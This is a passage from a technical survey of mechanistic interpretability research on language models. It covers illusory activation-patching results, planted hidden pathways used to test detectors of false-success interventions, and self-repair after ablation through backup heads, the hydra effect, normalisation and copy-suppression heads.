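In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to both the test and the label. They applied the test to the toy network's third hidden value, whose direction, (0, 0, 1), Makelov and colleagues consider genuine. Removing its null-space part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. Only a fifth of the effect remains, so the direction fails the test.

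This result depends on whether the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled. Its length is about 0.45, but Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the direction it defines, which means rescaling it to length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 and the genuine direction passes. However, the illusory direction then passes too, because the toy network has a single output and only one direction lies outside the null-space. The toy network is therefore a poor place to judge the test. The test is much more informative in GPT-2 small, where 768 dimensions of each MLP's activity lie outside the null-space.

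Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from real models is weak. The MLP direction changed only 4.2% of predictions, whereas directions they had found in another model and task changed about 85%. They interpret the low figure as a failure to find anything. They add that a large percentage drop in the logit difference can be trivial. For example, if the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference halves but the prediction stays the same.

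That example doesn't describe the IOI result well. The average logit difference there is about 3.5, so a fall of 46.7% is roughly 1.6, which is large for one component when several usually carry the same signal. The objection to the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts, so training may only have found a direction that returns the other answer. In the IOI experiment, they tested on new names and sentence templates.

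Researchers still disagree about what counts as the network's real mechanism. Wu and colleagues argue that these directions are facts about how the network represents information. One can describe the toy network as computing x − x + x, where two copies of the signal cancel and one remains, and under that description the "illusory" direction is a real copy. Makelov and colleagues concede that the layer 8 MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel, but they consider this unlikely because the same reasoning would put a cancelling pair in nearly every intermediate MLP. Their experiment with random weights supports their view, at least for claims about what the network learned.

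The two sides disagree less than the titles suggest. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version by Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024), whose abstract attributes the illusions to "naïve approaches" to patching along directions. Makelov and colleagues had already recommended searching the residual stream, where they expect fewer illusions, and checking a direction's role with evidence beyond its effect on the output.

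### Planting hidden pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful patches work for the wrong reason, so it is hard to test a method for detecting them. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by adding hidden pathways to pretrained GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B models.

Each planted unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), where x is the input to a later MLP layer. The output is zero unless u·x, the activity along direction u, exceeds the threshold b. Liu and Chen set b slightly above the highest value of u·x on any of their test prompts, so the unit is inactive on all of those prompts and the model's answers stay the same. An intervention, however, can push u·x above b. Each configuration with pathways contains 24 such units, and the pathways come in four kinds.

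| Kind | Where the units send their output | What is unusual when the pathway is active |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Directly to the residual stream | Units that are otherwise always inactive become active |
| Hijack | One existing neuron | That neuron leaves its normal range |
| Distributed | 64 existing neurons | Several neurons leave their normal ranges |
| In-range | 128 existing neurons, each capped at its normal range | Only the combination of values |

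The models chose between "is" and "are" after phrases such as "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases such as "The king from Paris said that". Liu and Chen made 1,405,500 interventions on the residual stream across 928 configurations, using full patches, mean-difference patches and several versions of DAS. They then repeated each run with the planted pathways switched off, and counted a successful intervention as a false success if it stopped working.

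### Why distance doesn't reveal false successes

Researchers often check an intervention by measuring how far the patched activation is from ordinary ones. Liu and Chen evaluated such checks by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen false success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect check has an AUROC of 1, and guessing has an AUROC of 0.5. Distance to the nearest ordinary activation had an AUROC between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task, so false successes were usually closer to ordinary activations than genuine ones were. Its AUROC never exceeded 0.62 on either task.

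Distance is uninformative partly because it also counts harmless changes in the null-space. In a small synthetic network, a distance threshold low enough to catch 90% of the harmful cases also flagged more than 90% of the harmless ones. This doesn't explain why distance scores below 0.5, which is worse than chance. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, typical-looking change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, whereas a genuine success often needs a larger change. Researchers mostly draw conclusions from successful interventions. When Liu and Chen included failed ones too, distance did somewhat better than chance, scoring 0.53 to 0.84 at detecting interventions in which a pathway supplied most of the decision.

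Current practice still relies on distance from ordinary activations. *reward-lens*, a software library for reward models, labels an unusual activation pernicious if the patch has a large effect and harmless if it has a small one. This rule labels a genuine success pernicious if its activation is far from ordinary ones, and it never flags a false success whose activation stays close to them.

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that interventions on Google's Gemma 3 left activations with a cosine similarity above 0.99 to their original values, where 1 means the same direction. This is weak evidence that the activations stayed on-distribution, because 95% of pairs of ordinary activations at those positions had a similarity of about 0.997 or more. Interventions at different token positions moved activations by similar amounts, but only those at one position produced the effect.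 This is better evidence because it makes general damage to the model an unlikely explanation, although a hidden pathway at that position remains possible.

### Testing what happens downstream

Liu and Chen's own test, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, checks whether the answer depends on unusual activity in later layers:

1. Run the model on ordinary prompts and record the normal range of each later MLP neuron, separately for each answer. The range excludes the most extreme 0.1% of values at either end.
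2. Apply the intervention and note the answer.
3. Repeat the intervention, but force every later neuron to stay within its normal range for that answer.
4. Measure how much of the logit difference in favour of the answer disappears, and divide it by the typical logit difference on ordinary prompts.

For example, suppose an intervention produces a logit difference of 3 in favour of "she", forcing the neurons into their normal ranges reduces this to 0.5, and the typical logit difference is 4. The score is (3 − 0.5)/4 ≈ 0.63. A change in the null-space scores zero because it doesn't affect the later neurons. You can also run the test without knowing where the hidden pathways are.

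A variant first moves each layer's activity towards its 30 nearest ordinary activations for the same answer, to correct unusual combinations of values as well as unusual single values.

| Detector | AUROC, silent, hijack and distributed pathways | AUROC, in-range pathways |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest ordinary activation | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Forcing neurons into their normal ranges | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
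| Moving activity towards ordinary combinations first | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for silent pathways result partly from how Liu and Chen defined a false success. The normal range of a silent unit is zero, so the test switches the unit off, which is almost the same as their definition.

In-range pathways are the harder case, and no detector worked reliably on them. Every neuron is already within its normal range, so forcing it to stay there changes little. On the three larger models, the basic test scored only 0.39 to 0.70. The variant did better on both Pythia models (0.73 to 0.85) and on the "is"/"are" task in Qwen2.5-7B (0.85), but was no better than guessing on Qwen2.5-7B's pronoun task (0.48).

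The experiments also showed that optimisation tends to find hidden pathways. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with deliberately planted silent, hijack or distributed pathways, 81–100% of its successes on the pronoun task relied mainly on those pathways. On the "is"/"are" task, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2 small but 17–76% in the larger models. DAS learns whatever direction produces the target answer, so a high success rate doesn't show that the direction belongs to the network's own mechanism. Because the pathways were planted, these percentages don't measure how common such pathways are in ordinary models.

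### Do unmodified models have hidden pathways?

Liu and Chen then applied the basic test to the original models, adding the IOI task for all but Pythia-1.4B. They counted a success as suspicious if it lost more than one typical logit difference when they forced later neurons into their normal ranges. For full patches, mean-difference patches and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes were suspicious in any model and task.

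Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the direction ordinary DAS had found, or the directions along which activations vary most. If the excluded directions contain the whole genuine signal, any remaining success must come from somewhere else. In Pythia-6.9B, with only one of the most variable directions excluded, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times, and none of the successes was suspicious. Liu and Chen attribute this to the genuine signal extending beyond the excluded directions.

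In Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, 49 of 154 successes on the "is"/"are" task (about 32%) were suspicious with one of the most variable directions excluded, and 47 of 155 (about 30%) were suspicious with four excluded. On the pronoun task, the shares were 14% and 12%, from about 70 successes each. All the suspicious cases came from interventions at the last token, which drove normally active neurons beyond their usual ranges. Full patches at the same place produced no suspicious cases.

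These are only possible false successes, since nobody knows the true mechanism in an unmodified model. Forcing neurons into their normal ranges can also trigger responses in later layers, which may make the answer seem to depend more on the unusual activity than it did.

The low numbers for GPT-2 and Pythia also have limits. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80–94% of false successes from silent, hijack and distributed pathways, but at most 2.6% of those from in-range pathways, which rely on unusual combinations of normal values. The check would therefore have missed nearly all reliance on such combinations in GPT-2 and Pythia. It also covered only MLP neurons at the last token position, and only every second later layer in the two largest models, so it could miss pathways through attention heads or other positions. All the interventions were on the residual stream,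 so the results provide little evidence about patches inside MLP layers, where Makelov and colleagues found their illusion.

### Keeping interventions near normal states

Another approach is to design interventions that keep activations close to ordinary ones from the start. Grant and colleagues added a penalty, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training of DAS. If a patch should produce an activation that represents "John, second position", they average the ordinary activations that represent the same thing and penalise the patched activation for differing from that average. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty reduced divergence without lowering the patches' success rate.

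In a synthetic task, Grant and colleagues trained DAS with a version of this penalty alone, which reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007 and left accuracy above 99%. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. However, the penalty's target is an average, so it can be as unnatural as the replacement value in mean ablation. Grant and colleagues caution that reducing divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't remove it.

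In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on one billion residual stream activations from a Llama model, so that it learned to turn random noise into realistic activations. To correct an altered activation, they mix it with noise and have the diffusion model remove the noise in 20 steps. This moves the activation back towards ordinary ones while keeping most of its meaning.

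One test of the diffusion model's correction used steering, in which a researcher adds a vector to a language model's activations to make it express some concept. Across 500 sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 8B, the correction made the text more fluent at the same strength of the concept. This shows that some of the damage from steering came from unnatural activations. Fluency can't measure whether the corrected activations work through the language model's ordinary mechanism. The diffusion model also treats each token's activation separately, so it can't detect activations that are individually normal but inconsistent with each other.

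*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fits a curved surface to ordinary activations and moves only along it. If the activations form a circle, for example, the method moves around the rim instead of cutting through the middle. This keeps the patched activation on the fitted surface, but the method, like others that check only the place of the intervention, can miss problems elsewhere in the network. In Liu and Chen's experiments, false successes were often closer to ordinary activations than genuine ones were.

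Liu and Chen therefore penalised unusual activity in later layers when training DAS, though only in GPT-2 small. On the pronoun task with silent, hijack or distributed pathways, the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%, while the share of successes that relied mainly on planted pathways fell from at least 98.5% to less than 5%. The penalty worked much less well when they prevented DAS from using the directions that carry the genuine signal: DAS succeeded less often, but 92–100% of the remaining successes still relied on the planted pathways.

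## What happens in the rest of the network when a component is removed?

When a component is removed, some later components change what they write to the residual stream, and these changes usually compensate for part of the missing contribution. Researchers have seen this with zero, mean and resample ablation, so choosing a better replacement value doesn't prevent it. Three studies from 2022 to 2024 established the pattern, each on a broader range of text than the last.

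| Study | Model | Text | What the researchers ablated | Output score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-2 small | IOI sentences | Three name-mover heads together | Logit difference between the two names |
| McGrath and colleagues | A Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters | 1,209 factual prompts | One attention or MLP layer at a time | Logit of the model's top token |
| Rushing and Nanda | Pythia-1B and several others | General text | One attention head at a time | Logit of the actual next token |

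Because the studies used different output scores, their percentages are only roughly comparable.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name mover heads in their IOI circuit. They worried that they had, because most roles in the circuit belonged to several similar heads. When they mean-ablated all three known name movers at once, they were surprised that the logit difference fell by only 5%, from 3.56 to about 3.38.

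Wang and colleagues then repeated their path-patching experiment in the ablated network to see which heads now affected the output directly. Heads that had contributed only slightly before were now the main contributors. The researchers excluded those that already had another role in the circuit and called the eight remaining heads with an effect above 2% backup name movers. They describe this selection as arbitrary, so the number eight partly reflects the threshold.

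Only four of the eight heads (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) behave much like name movers. Two others (10.2 and 11.9) attend equally to both names and copy both. Head 11.2 mainly copies the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and head 9.7 attends to the second occurrence of that name.

The ablation also changed the two heads that lower the correct name's score, 10.7 and 11.10. Both opposed the correct name less, and 10.7 began to support it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) therefore attributes the self-repair on this task to both backup heads, which attend more to the names, and these negative heads, which attend less. Ahmad and colleagues also found that seven of the ten later heads they could test were already pushing against the name movers' signal in the intact network, so a "backup" head is not necessarily idle before an ablation.

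The discovery exposed a weakness in the usual test of whether a circuit is faithful, which made the backup heads look unnecessary. A simpler circuit with no backup or negative heads came within about 0.1 of the full network's logit difference, while the 26-head circuit was off by 0.46.

Wang and colleagues therefore added a test of completeness. If F is the average logit difference, M the full network, C the circuit and K a set of heads within the circuit, they remove K from both and calculate

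incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|.

When the three name movers are removed, the full network still performs the task, but a circuit without backup heads has nothing to replace them. The simpler circuit clearly failed this kind of test. The 26-head circuit passed when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found one with an incompleteness of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Even with eight backup heads, the circuit didn't include everything the network could use to compensate.

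### Repeating the measurement in 2026

Gong and colleagues repeated the measurement with zero ablation on four samples of 96 sentences, all built from one template. They found a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11%. That is roughly twice the percentage that Wang and colleagues reported, but the two studies used different replacement values and different sentences.

As the researchers removed more of the three name movers, the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose in steps from 0.57 to 1.68, rather than only after all three were gone. Removing the name movers and backup heads together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. This excess is an interaction, which experiments on one head at a time can't detect.

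The backup heads' contribution could rise without preserving the answer, so Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the backup heads at their outputs from the intact network, which kept them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57, to about 1.72. The backup heads' response therefore protects the answer. But two-thirds of the original logit difference remained without it, so these eight heads only partly explain why the answer survives.

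### The hydra effect: ablating whole layers

Wang and colleagues didn't know whether compensation occurred outside their one task and model. McGrath and colleagues found it in a much larger model while working on automated ablation. They prompted the model for facts, such as the sport Honus Wagner played professionally. They resample-ablated each layer at the last token, using 15 replacements, and tracked the logit of the token the intact model ranked first. They subtracted the average logit over the vocabulary from it, since raising every logit equally doesn't change the probabilities.

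For most prompts and layers, a layer's direct contribution was larger than the drop caused by ablating it. To find out why, McGrath and colleagues compared every layer's direct contribution before and after each ablation. Ablating a layer cannot change the layers before it, so any difference must come from later ones.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports that when attention layer 18 was ablated on one prompt, attention layer 20 contributed much more than before, while the other attention layers barely changed. The paper names this the hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when one is cut off. It acknowledges that the comparison is loose, because sometimes only one layer grows in importance and the network still ends up worse off on average. The late MLP layers lowered the top token's logit in the intact model, and they lowered it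 less after the ablation. Erasure, in which a later component writes against what an earlier one wrote, weakens when the earlier component's output is removed.

McGrath and colleagues added all these changes together to get the *compensatory effect*. If d(l) is the direct contribution of a later layer l in the intact model, and d′(l) is its contribution after the ablation, then

compensatory effect = Σ [d′(l) − d(l)],

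where the sum covers all the attention and MLP layers that come after the ablated one.

For example, suppose the ablated attention layer had contributed 3.0 to the top token's logit. After the ablation, a later attention layer's contribution rises from 0.5 to 1.7, and the combined contribution of the later MLPs rises from −1.5 to −0.6. Ignoring the final normalisation, the compensatory effect is 1.2 + 0.9 = 2.1. This offsets 70% of the removed contribution, so the logit falls by 0.9.

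The researchers calculated this for every layer and all 1,209 prompts, and then fitted a straight line relating each attention layer's direct contribution to the compensatory effect. Two results from these fits are easy to confuse:

- **The fit** describes how predictable the compensation is. It was best at layer 23 of 32, where the line explained 92% of the variance.
- **The slope** describes how much of the loss the network makes up. It was below 1 at every layer after layer 13, and the researchers put the restoration at about 70% in the middle layers, where the effects were strongest.

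The 92% is the share of the variance that the line explains, not the share of the loss that the network recovered. If a layer contributed 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts and the compensation was 0.7, 1.4 and 2.1, the line would explain all of the variance, but the network would have recovered only 70% of the loss each time.

Later attention layers contributed considerably more to the compensation when the ablation was in an earlier layer. By layer 22 the MLP response was the better predictor, and at layer 23 almost all of the compensation came from MLPs. The most predictable compensation in the study was therefore mostly reduced erasure, with little of the hydra effect in the strict sense.

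Direct contribution and compensation were poorly correlated in early and late layers, for different reasons. Early layers contribute almost nothing directly to the output, so when one is ablated, later layers have hardly any direct contribution to replace. The ablation still does great damage, because later layers depend on the information the early layer supplies. Late layers do contribute directly, but few layers remain after them to compensate.

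### Single heads on general text

Both of these studies used narrow sets of prompts, and ablating a whole layer is a drastic change. Rushing and Nanda tested whether the same thing happens when only one head is removed and the input is ordinary text. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of The Pile, its training dataset, resample-ablated each head in turn, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They repeated the experiment on other models, including GPT-2 and Llama-7B.

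Self-repair is the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. Ablation here replaces the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which rarely favours the correct token, so the head's direct effect falls to about zero. For a head with a direct effect of 0.5, the possible results are as follows.

| Change in the logit | Self-repair | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | No repair |
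| −0.2 | 0.3 | Partial repair |
| 0 | 0.5 | Complete repair |
| +0.1 | 0.6 | Overshoot: the model predicts the token better without the head |
| −0.7 | −0.2 | Breakage: later components also do worse |

Rushing and Nanda found partial repair for many heads, across model families and sizes. It occurred even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no attention or MLP layer follows the ablated head and only the final normalisation can compensate. On general text, removing a repaired head still caused a small but noticeable loss on average.

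These averages hide large differences between tokens. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 showed repair on average, but the amount per token ranged from far less than the head's contribution to far more. For head 20.14, the size of the contribution hardly predicted the change in the logit, even though some contributions were large. This would happen if later components replaced nearly everything the head wrote, because the logit would then barely change however much the head had contributed. The results for single heads were no cleaner than those for whole layers, although Rushing and Nanda had hoped they would be.

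The variation makes it hard to state a typical percentage of repair. Each head makes a large direct contribution on only a few tokens. If a head contributes 0.01 and the logit happens to rise by 0.1 after its removal, self-repair is 0.11, or 1,100% of the contribution. A few such tokens can dominate an average, so Rushing and Nanda compared models using only the 2% of tokens on which each head contributed most. Their results may not hold for the other 98%.

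### Model size and the amount of repair

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) used the IOI task to compare repair across six Pythia models trained on the same data in the same order. In each model, they ranked the heads that find and copy the correct name, then zero-ablated enough of them to directly remove about 0.8 from the logit difference. They chose the heads on one set of sentences and measured the effect on 2,000 others.

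| Model | Direct contribution removed | Change in the logit difference | Share made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | +0.07 | 108% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | +0.23 | 128% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | +0.03 | 104% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | −0.48 | 46% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | −0.56 | 32% |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | −0.58 | 32% |

The three smaller models did slightly better after losing heads that supported the right answer, while the two largest lost about two-thirds of what those heads had contributed. After a removal of 0.5, Pythia-410M ended about 0.05 above its original logit difference, and Pythia-12B lost about 0.38.

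The larger models still respond. When Gupta and colleagues froze the main backup heads in Pythia-12B at their intact outputs, the loss grew from 0.58 to 0.88. When they also froze the heads that oppose the correct name, the loss reached 1.02, more than the ablated heads had contributed, so without these responses other parts of the network would have made the loss worse. The response is also spread across more heads in the larger model. Covering 90% of the heads' helpful changes took one head in Pythia-1B and 34 in Pythia-12B. Gupta and colleagues suggest that some of these changes may cancel each other, but they have not tested this.

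Size alone doesn't determine how much a model repairs. McGrath and colleagues' Chinchilla model is about as large as Pythia-6.9B, yet it restored about 70% of the loss in its middle layers. The two experiments differ in training data, task, replacement value and how much of the network was removed, so it is hard to say which difference matters. The Pythia comparison also includes only one trained model of each size, although Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in OPT, a family of models from Meta.

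Repair can also occur when no heads are removed. In Pythia-410M, rounding the weights of ten name-copying heads to 4-bit precision with a deliberately crude method left the heads active but reduced their contribution to the logit difference by 1.70. The model's final logit difference fell by only 0.54. So repair doesn't depend on the unusual state in which a head's output is missing altogether.

### Heads that seem to go unrepaired

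Rushing and Nanda report anecdotally that two kinds of attention head don't seem to undergo self-repair. *Previous-token heads* copy information from each token to the next position. *Induction heads* continue repeated patterns. If "A B" appeared earlier and "A" appears again, they help the model predict "B". Rushing and Nanda suggest that a model may rely on these two kinds of head for basic operations on nearly every prompt, and so have no backup heads for them.

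Later evidence only partly supports this. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) mean-ablated the five strongest induction heads in each of several models and measured how much of their ability to continue repeated sequences the models lost. The loss was smallest in GPT-2 large (3.6%) and GPT-2 medium (4.7%), where the rest of the network evidently could continue the sequences almost as well without those heads, but it reached 63.7% in another model.

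These small losses don't prove that other heads changed their behaviour. A model with dozens of induction heads might lose little when five are removed because the others were already doing enough. To distinguish ordinary redundancy from self-repair, a researcher would have to check whether the remaining heads contribute more after the ablation than before.

### What a circuit search can still detect

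Many circuit searches ablate components one at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output most. Such a search would be useless if the rest of the network always compensated fully for the missing component. McGrath and colleagues point out that compensation is usually incomplete, so some change in the output remains.

Rushing and Nanda add that a search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and that a few components matter far more than the rest. Suppose one head contributes 2.0 to the score and most others contribute about 0.02. If the rest of the network compensates for 70% of the loss when that head is ablated, the score still falls by 0.6, which is 30 times the effect of a typical head. The search therefore still finds the head, although it underestimates its contribution.

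Uneven repair can make ablation misrank heads whose contributions are fairly close. If a head contributes 0.5 but other components make up 80% of the loss when it is removed, its measured effect is only 0.1. It then ranks below a head that contributes 0.2 and has no backup. Ablation effects are also misleading where repair is complete or overshoots. In the smaller Pythia models, removing the heads that copied the correct name slightly improved the logit difference, so anyone relying on this change to find important heads would conclude that these were useless or even harmful.

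### Recovered scores and recovered information

All three founding studies measure repair by scores at the output. But a component can also supply information that later components use, and a network might restore the score without restoring that information. For example, a head might raise the logit for "Mary" and also write a signal that the next word is a woman's name, which later layers could use for other purposes. If a backup head raises the logit by the same amount but doesn't write the signal, the repair would count as complete by these studies' measures.

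McGrath and colleagues found that most later attention layers kept contributing the same amount after an ablation, but they did not establish why. Those layers may never have used what the ablated layer wrote, or the compensating layer may have replaced the missing information as well as the missing score. The researchers suggested that ablating several layers together could help to distinguish these explanations.

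Rushing and Nanda call their focus on direct effects a strong limitation. Their formula also gives misleading results for heads that have no direct effect. Suppose a head helps only by supplying the name movers with information about which name to avoid, and that removing it would lower the correct logit by 1.6 if nothing replaced it. If another head supplies half of the missing information, the logit falls by only 0.8. The removed head's direct effect was zero before and after, so the formula gives a self-repair of −0.8 − 0 = −0.8. This negative value indicates breakage, even though the network made up half of the loss. The weak compensation that McGrath and colleagues measured for early layers is therefore poor evidence that nothing replaces what those layers do.

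## Which mechanisms make up the loss?

A network recovers part of the score it loses to an ablation in three ways. The final normalisation scales up the remaining contributions, later components that counteracted the removed component stop doing so, and other later components, such as backup heads, add more support for the answer. Each mechanism's share of the recovery differs greatly between models. On the IOI task, the second mechanism accounts for about two-thirds of the recovery in Pythia-410M and none of it in Pythia-1B.

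### A smaller residual stream makes the remaining logits larger

Rushing and Nanda found that the final normalisation does a noticeable part of the repair, though researchers often treat it as a technicality. They had expected attention heads and MLPs to do nearly all of the repair.

The simplest case is a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. Let r be the intact run's final residual stream and u the unembedding weights for the correct token. The normalisation scale is S in the intact run and S′ in the ablated run.

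1. In the intact run, the correct token's logit is (r·u)/S.
2. The ablation adds a vector c to r, where c is the replacement output minus the original output. The new logit is (r·u + c·u)/S′.
3. Direct effects use the intact run's scale, so the change in the head's direct effect, ΔDE, is (c·u)/S.
4. The new logit is therefore (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE). Subtracting the old logit gives

Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × ΔDE.

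The first term produces the repair. If the residual stream shrinks, S/S′ is greater than 1 and the whole logit grows. The second term is the loss of the head's own contribution, and this loss also grows slightly. For example, suppose the correct token's logit is 12 and the head contributed 0.5 to it.

| S/S′ | Growth of the existing logit | Loss of the head's contribution | Change in the logit | Self-repair |
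|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | −0.500 | −0.500 | 0 |
| 1.02 | +0.240 | −0.510 | −0.270 | 0.230 |
| 1.05 | +0.600 | −0.525 | +0.075 | 0.575 |

A 2% change in scale makes up for almost half of the loss because it applies to the whole logit, which is much larger than one head's contribution. In the last row, the logit rises even though the network has lost a helpful head. Rushing and Nanda saw this when they zero-ablated a last-layer head in Pythia-160M.

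The same factor multiplies every logit. Rushing and Nanda first subtract the average logit, so a larger factor moves the logits further from zero. This can make the model more confident, but it can't change which token ranks first. It also changes a logit difference less than the logit itself, because the difference is usually smaller. With S/S′ = 1.02, a logit difference of 3.5 grows by 0.07.

### Why the stream usually shrinks

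Removing a vector from a sum shortens the sum if the vector points in roughly the same direction as the rest. Suppose the residual stream has length 10, the head's output has length 1, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.3. Zero ablation changes the squared length from 100 to 100 − 2 × 3 + 1 = 95, so the length falls to about 9.75 and S/S′ is 1.026. Resample ablation also adds a new output. If it has length 1 and is perpendicular to what remains, the squared length is 96 and S/S′ is 1.021.

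Rushing and Nanda measured how ablating one last-layer head in Pythia-160M changed the size of the residual stream, using the 2% of a million tokens on which the head contributed most to the correct answer. The stream shrank on about 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. They suggest that when a head strongly predicts the right token, other components are probably predicting it too, so their outputs point the same way. A replacement output taken from unrelated text is unlikely to align as closely with the other components' outputs.

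These percentages describe one head, which Rushing and Nanda picked because it shows the effect clearly. They also found that the type of ablation matters more for some heads than others. In GPT-2 small, zero ablation changed the scale much more than the other two methods for one last-layer head, but all three had similar effects for another.

### How much of the repair comes from normalisation?

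Published estimates range from about 1% to about 30%, but they measure different quantities.

| Study | Intervention | Estimate | Share of what? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushing and Nanda | Resample-ablate one head on general text | About 30% | The head's direct effect |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Move one or two neurons towards their values for the opposite answer | At most 4.5% | The change in one later neuron's contribution |
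| Gupta and colleagues | Zero-ablate name-copying heads on the IOI task | 1–15%, depending on the Pythia model | The removed heads' direct contribution |

The 30% figure is rough. For each head, Rushing and Nanda took the 2% of tokens with the largest direct effects and, on each token, divided the repair from normalisation by the head's direct effect. They clipped these ratios to between 0% and 100% before averaging, which can inflate the average when the data are noisy. If the repair is −80% on one token and +80% on another, the true average is zero, but the clipped average is 40%. Rushing and Nanda treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement.

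They also describe the 30% as a share of *self-repair*, which is different from a share of the direct effect. If a network restores 60% of an ablated head's direct effect, and normalisation supplies 30 percentage points of that, then normalisation accounts for half of the self-repair.

Ahmad and colleagues asked whether normalisation could explain changes in individual neurons while chat models judged statements true or false. If only the scale changed, each later neuron's contribution would be multiplied by the same positive factor, which cannot change its sign. One neuron's contribution in Qwen2.5-7B rose by 6.94, from −2.86 to +4.08. The scale factor of 0.89 would by itself have moved it only to about −2.55. That shift is 4.5% of the observed change, the largest share they found. In half of the 12 cases they tabulated, normalisation would have moved the contribution in the wrong direction.

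This result is compatible with a large normalisation effect under ordinary ablation, for two reasons. First, Ahmad and colleagues pushed the earlier neuron's output towards the opposite answer, sometimes well beyond its natural value, instead of removing it. Adding a large opposing vector can lengthen the residual stream, and a factor of 0.89 means that it did. They say their result does not carry over to experiments that delete a component. Second, they looked at one later neuron at a time. A factor of 1.05 adds 0.6 to a logit of 12, but changes a neuron's contribution of −1.4 by only 0.07.

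Gupta and colleagues deleted components, and their estimates use nearly the same denominator as Rushing and Nanda's. Normalisation compensated for 15% of the removed contribution in Pythia-410M, but only 1% to 7% in the five larger models. Part of the gap between the two papers' estimates probably arises because Gupta and colleagues measured a logit difference of about 4, which a given change of scale affects less than it would a large single logit. They also averaged the effects without clipping them. Normalisation is therefore a serious confound when a researcher tracks one token's logit after removing a single late head, but a fairly small one for logit differences on the IOI task.

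### Opposition that disappears with its target

Suppose an early component adds x to the correct token's logit, and a later component responds by adding −0.7x. Together they add 0.3x. If a researcher ablates the early component, the later component's −0.7x disappears too. The direct effect of the ablation is −x, but the logit falls by only 0.3x, so self-repair is 0.7x even though no component has taken over the early component's function.

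Rushing and Nanda, who give this example, require the later component to respond to the earlier one. If both respond separately to a third component, ablating the earlier one leaves the −0.7x in place, and the logit falls by the full x.

McGrath and colleagues use a small model to show why total effects can't distinguish this mechanism from a true backup. A network receives an input u, an early component outputs x = u, and the final output is y = x + f. The later component f can work in two ways:

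- **Erasure:** f = −x. The output is always 0.
- **Backup:** f = 0 while x = u, but f = u if x takes any other value. If a researcher sets x to 0, the output is still u.

Setting x to 0 leaves the output of both networks unchanged. In the first, the later component cancels x, so x never affects the output. In the second, x does affect the output, and the later component replaces x when x is removed. Measuring the later component's contribution in the intact network distinguishes the two cases, because it is −x under erasure and zero under backup.

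### Copy-suppression heads

The best-understood case of erasure is head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the two heads that lower the correct name's score on the IOI task. *Copy Suppression* traces what it does on ordinary text. After "All's fair in love and", early layers tend to predict "love" again because it has just appeared. Head 10.7 responds to this prediction in the residual stream by attending back to the earlier "love" and lowering its logit, which makes "war" more likely.

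Two tests of the head's weights support this account. For 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's logit is among the ten it lowers most. For 96% of tokens, when the model is predicting a token, the head attends to that token more than to any other. Ablating everything the head does except this mechanism preserved 77% of its effect on the model's predictions. The head therefore does much the same thing on general text as on the IOI task, where it appears to work against the right answer.

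On the IOI task, the name movers write "Mary" into the residual stream, and the two negative heads respond by attending to "Mary" and lowering its score. To test this link, the researchers replaced only the negative heads' input from the name movers, using the name movers' output on sentences with three different names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the two names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10.

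To calculate each later component's share of the repair, the researchers ablated the name movers and recorded the component's contribution to the logit difference before (x) and after (y). Its share is its y − x divided by the sum of y − x over all later components. The two negative heads together had a share of 39%. The formula leaves out the effect of normalisation because it covers only components.

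Copy-suppression heads can also compensate for each other. If head 10.7 is ablated, the signal reaching head 11.10 still strongly predicts the token that head 10.7 would have suppressed, so head 11.10 suppresses it more. This repair preserves a negative contribution, so a researcher who ablates head 10.7 will underestimate how much that head lowers the token's score.
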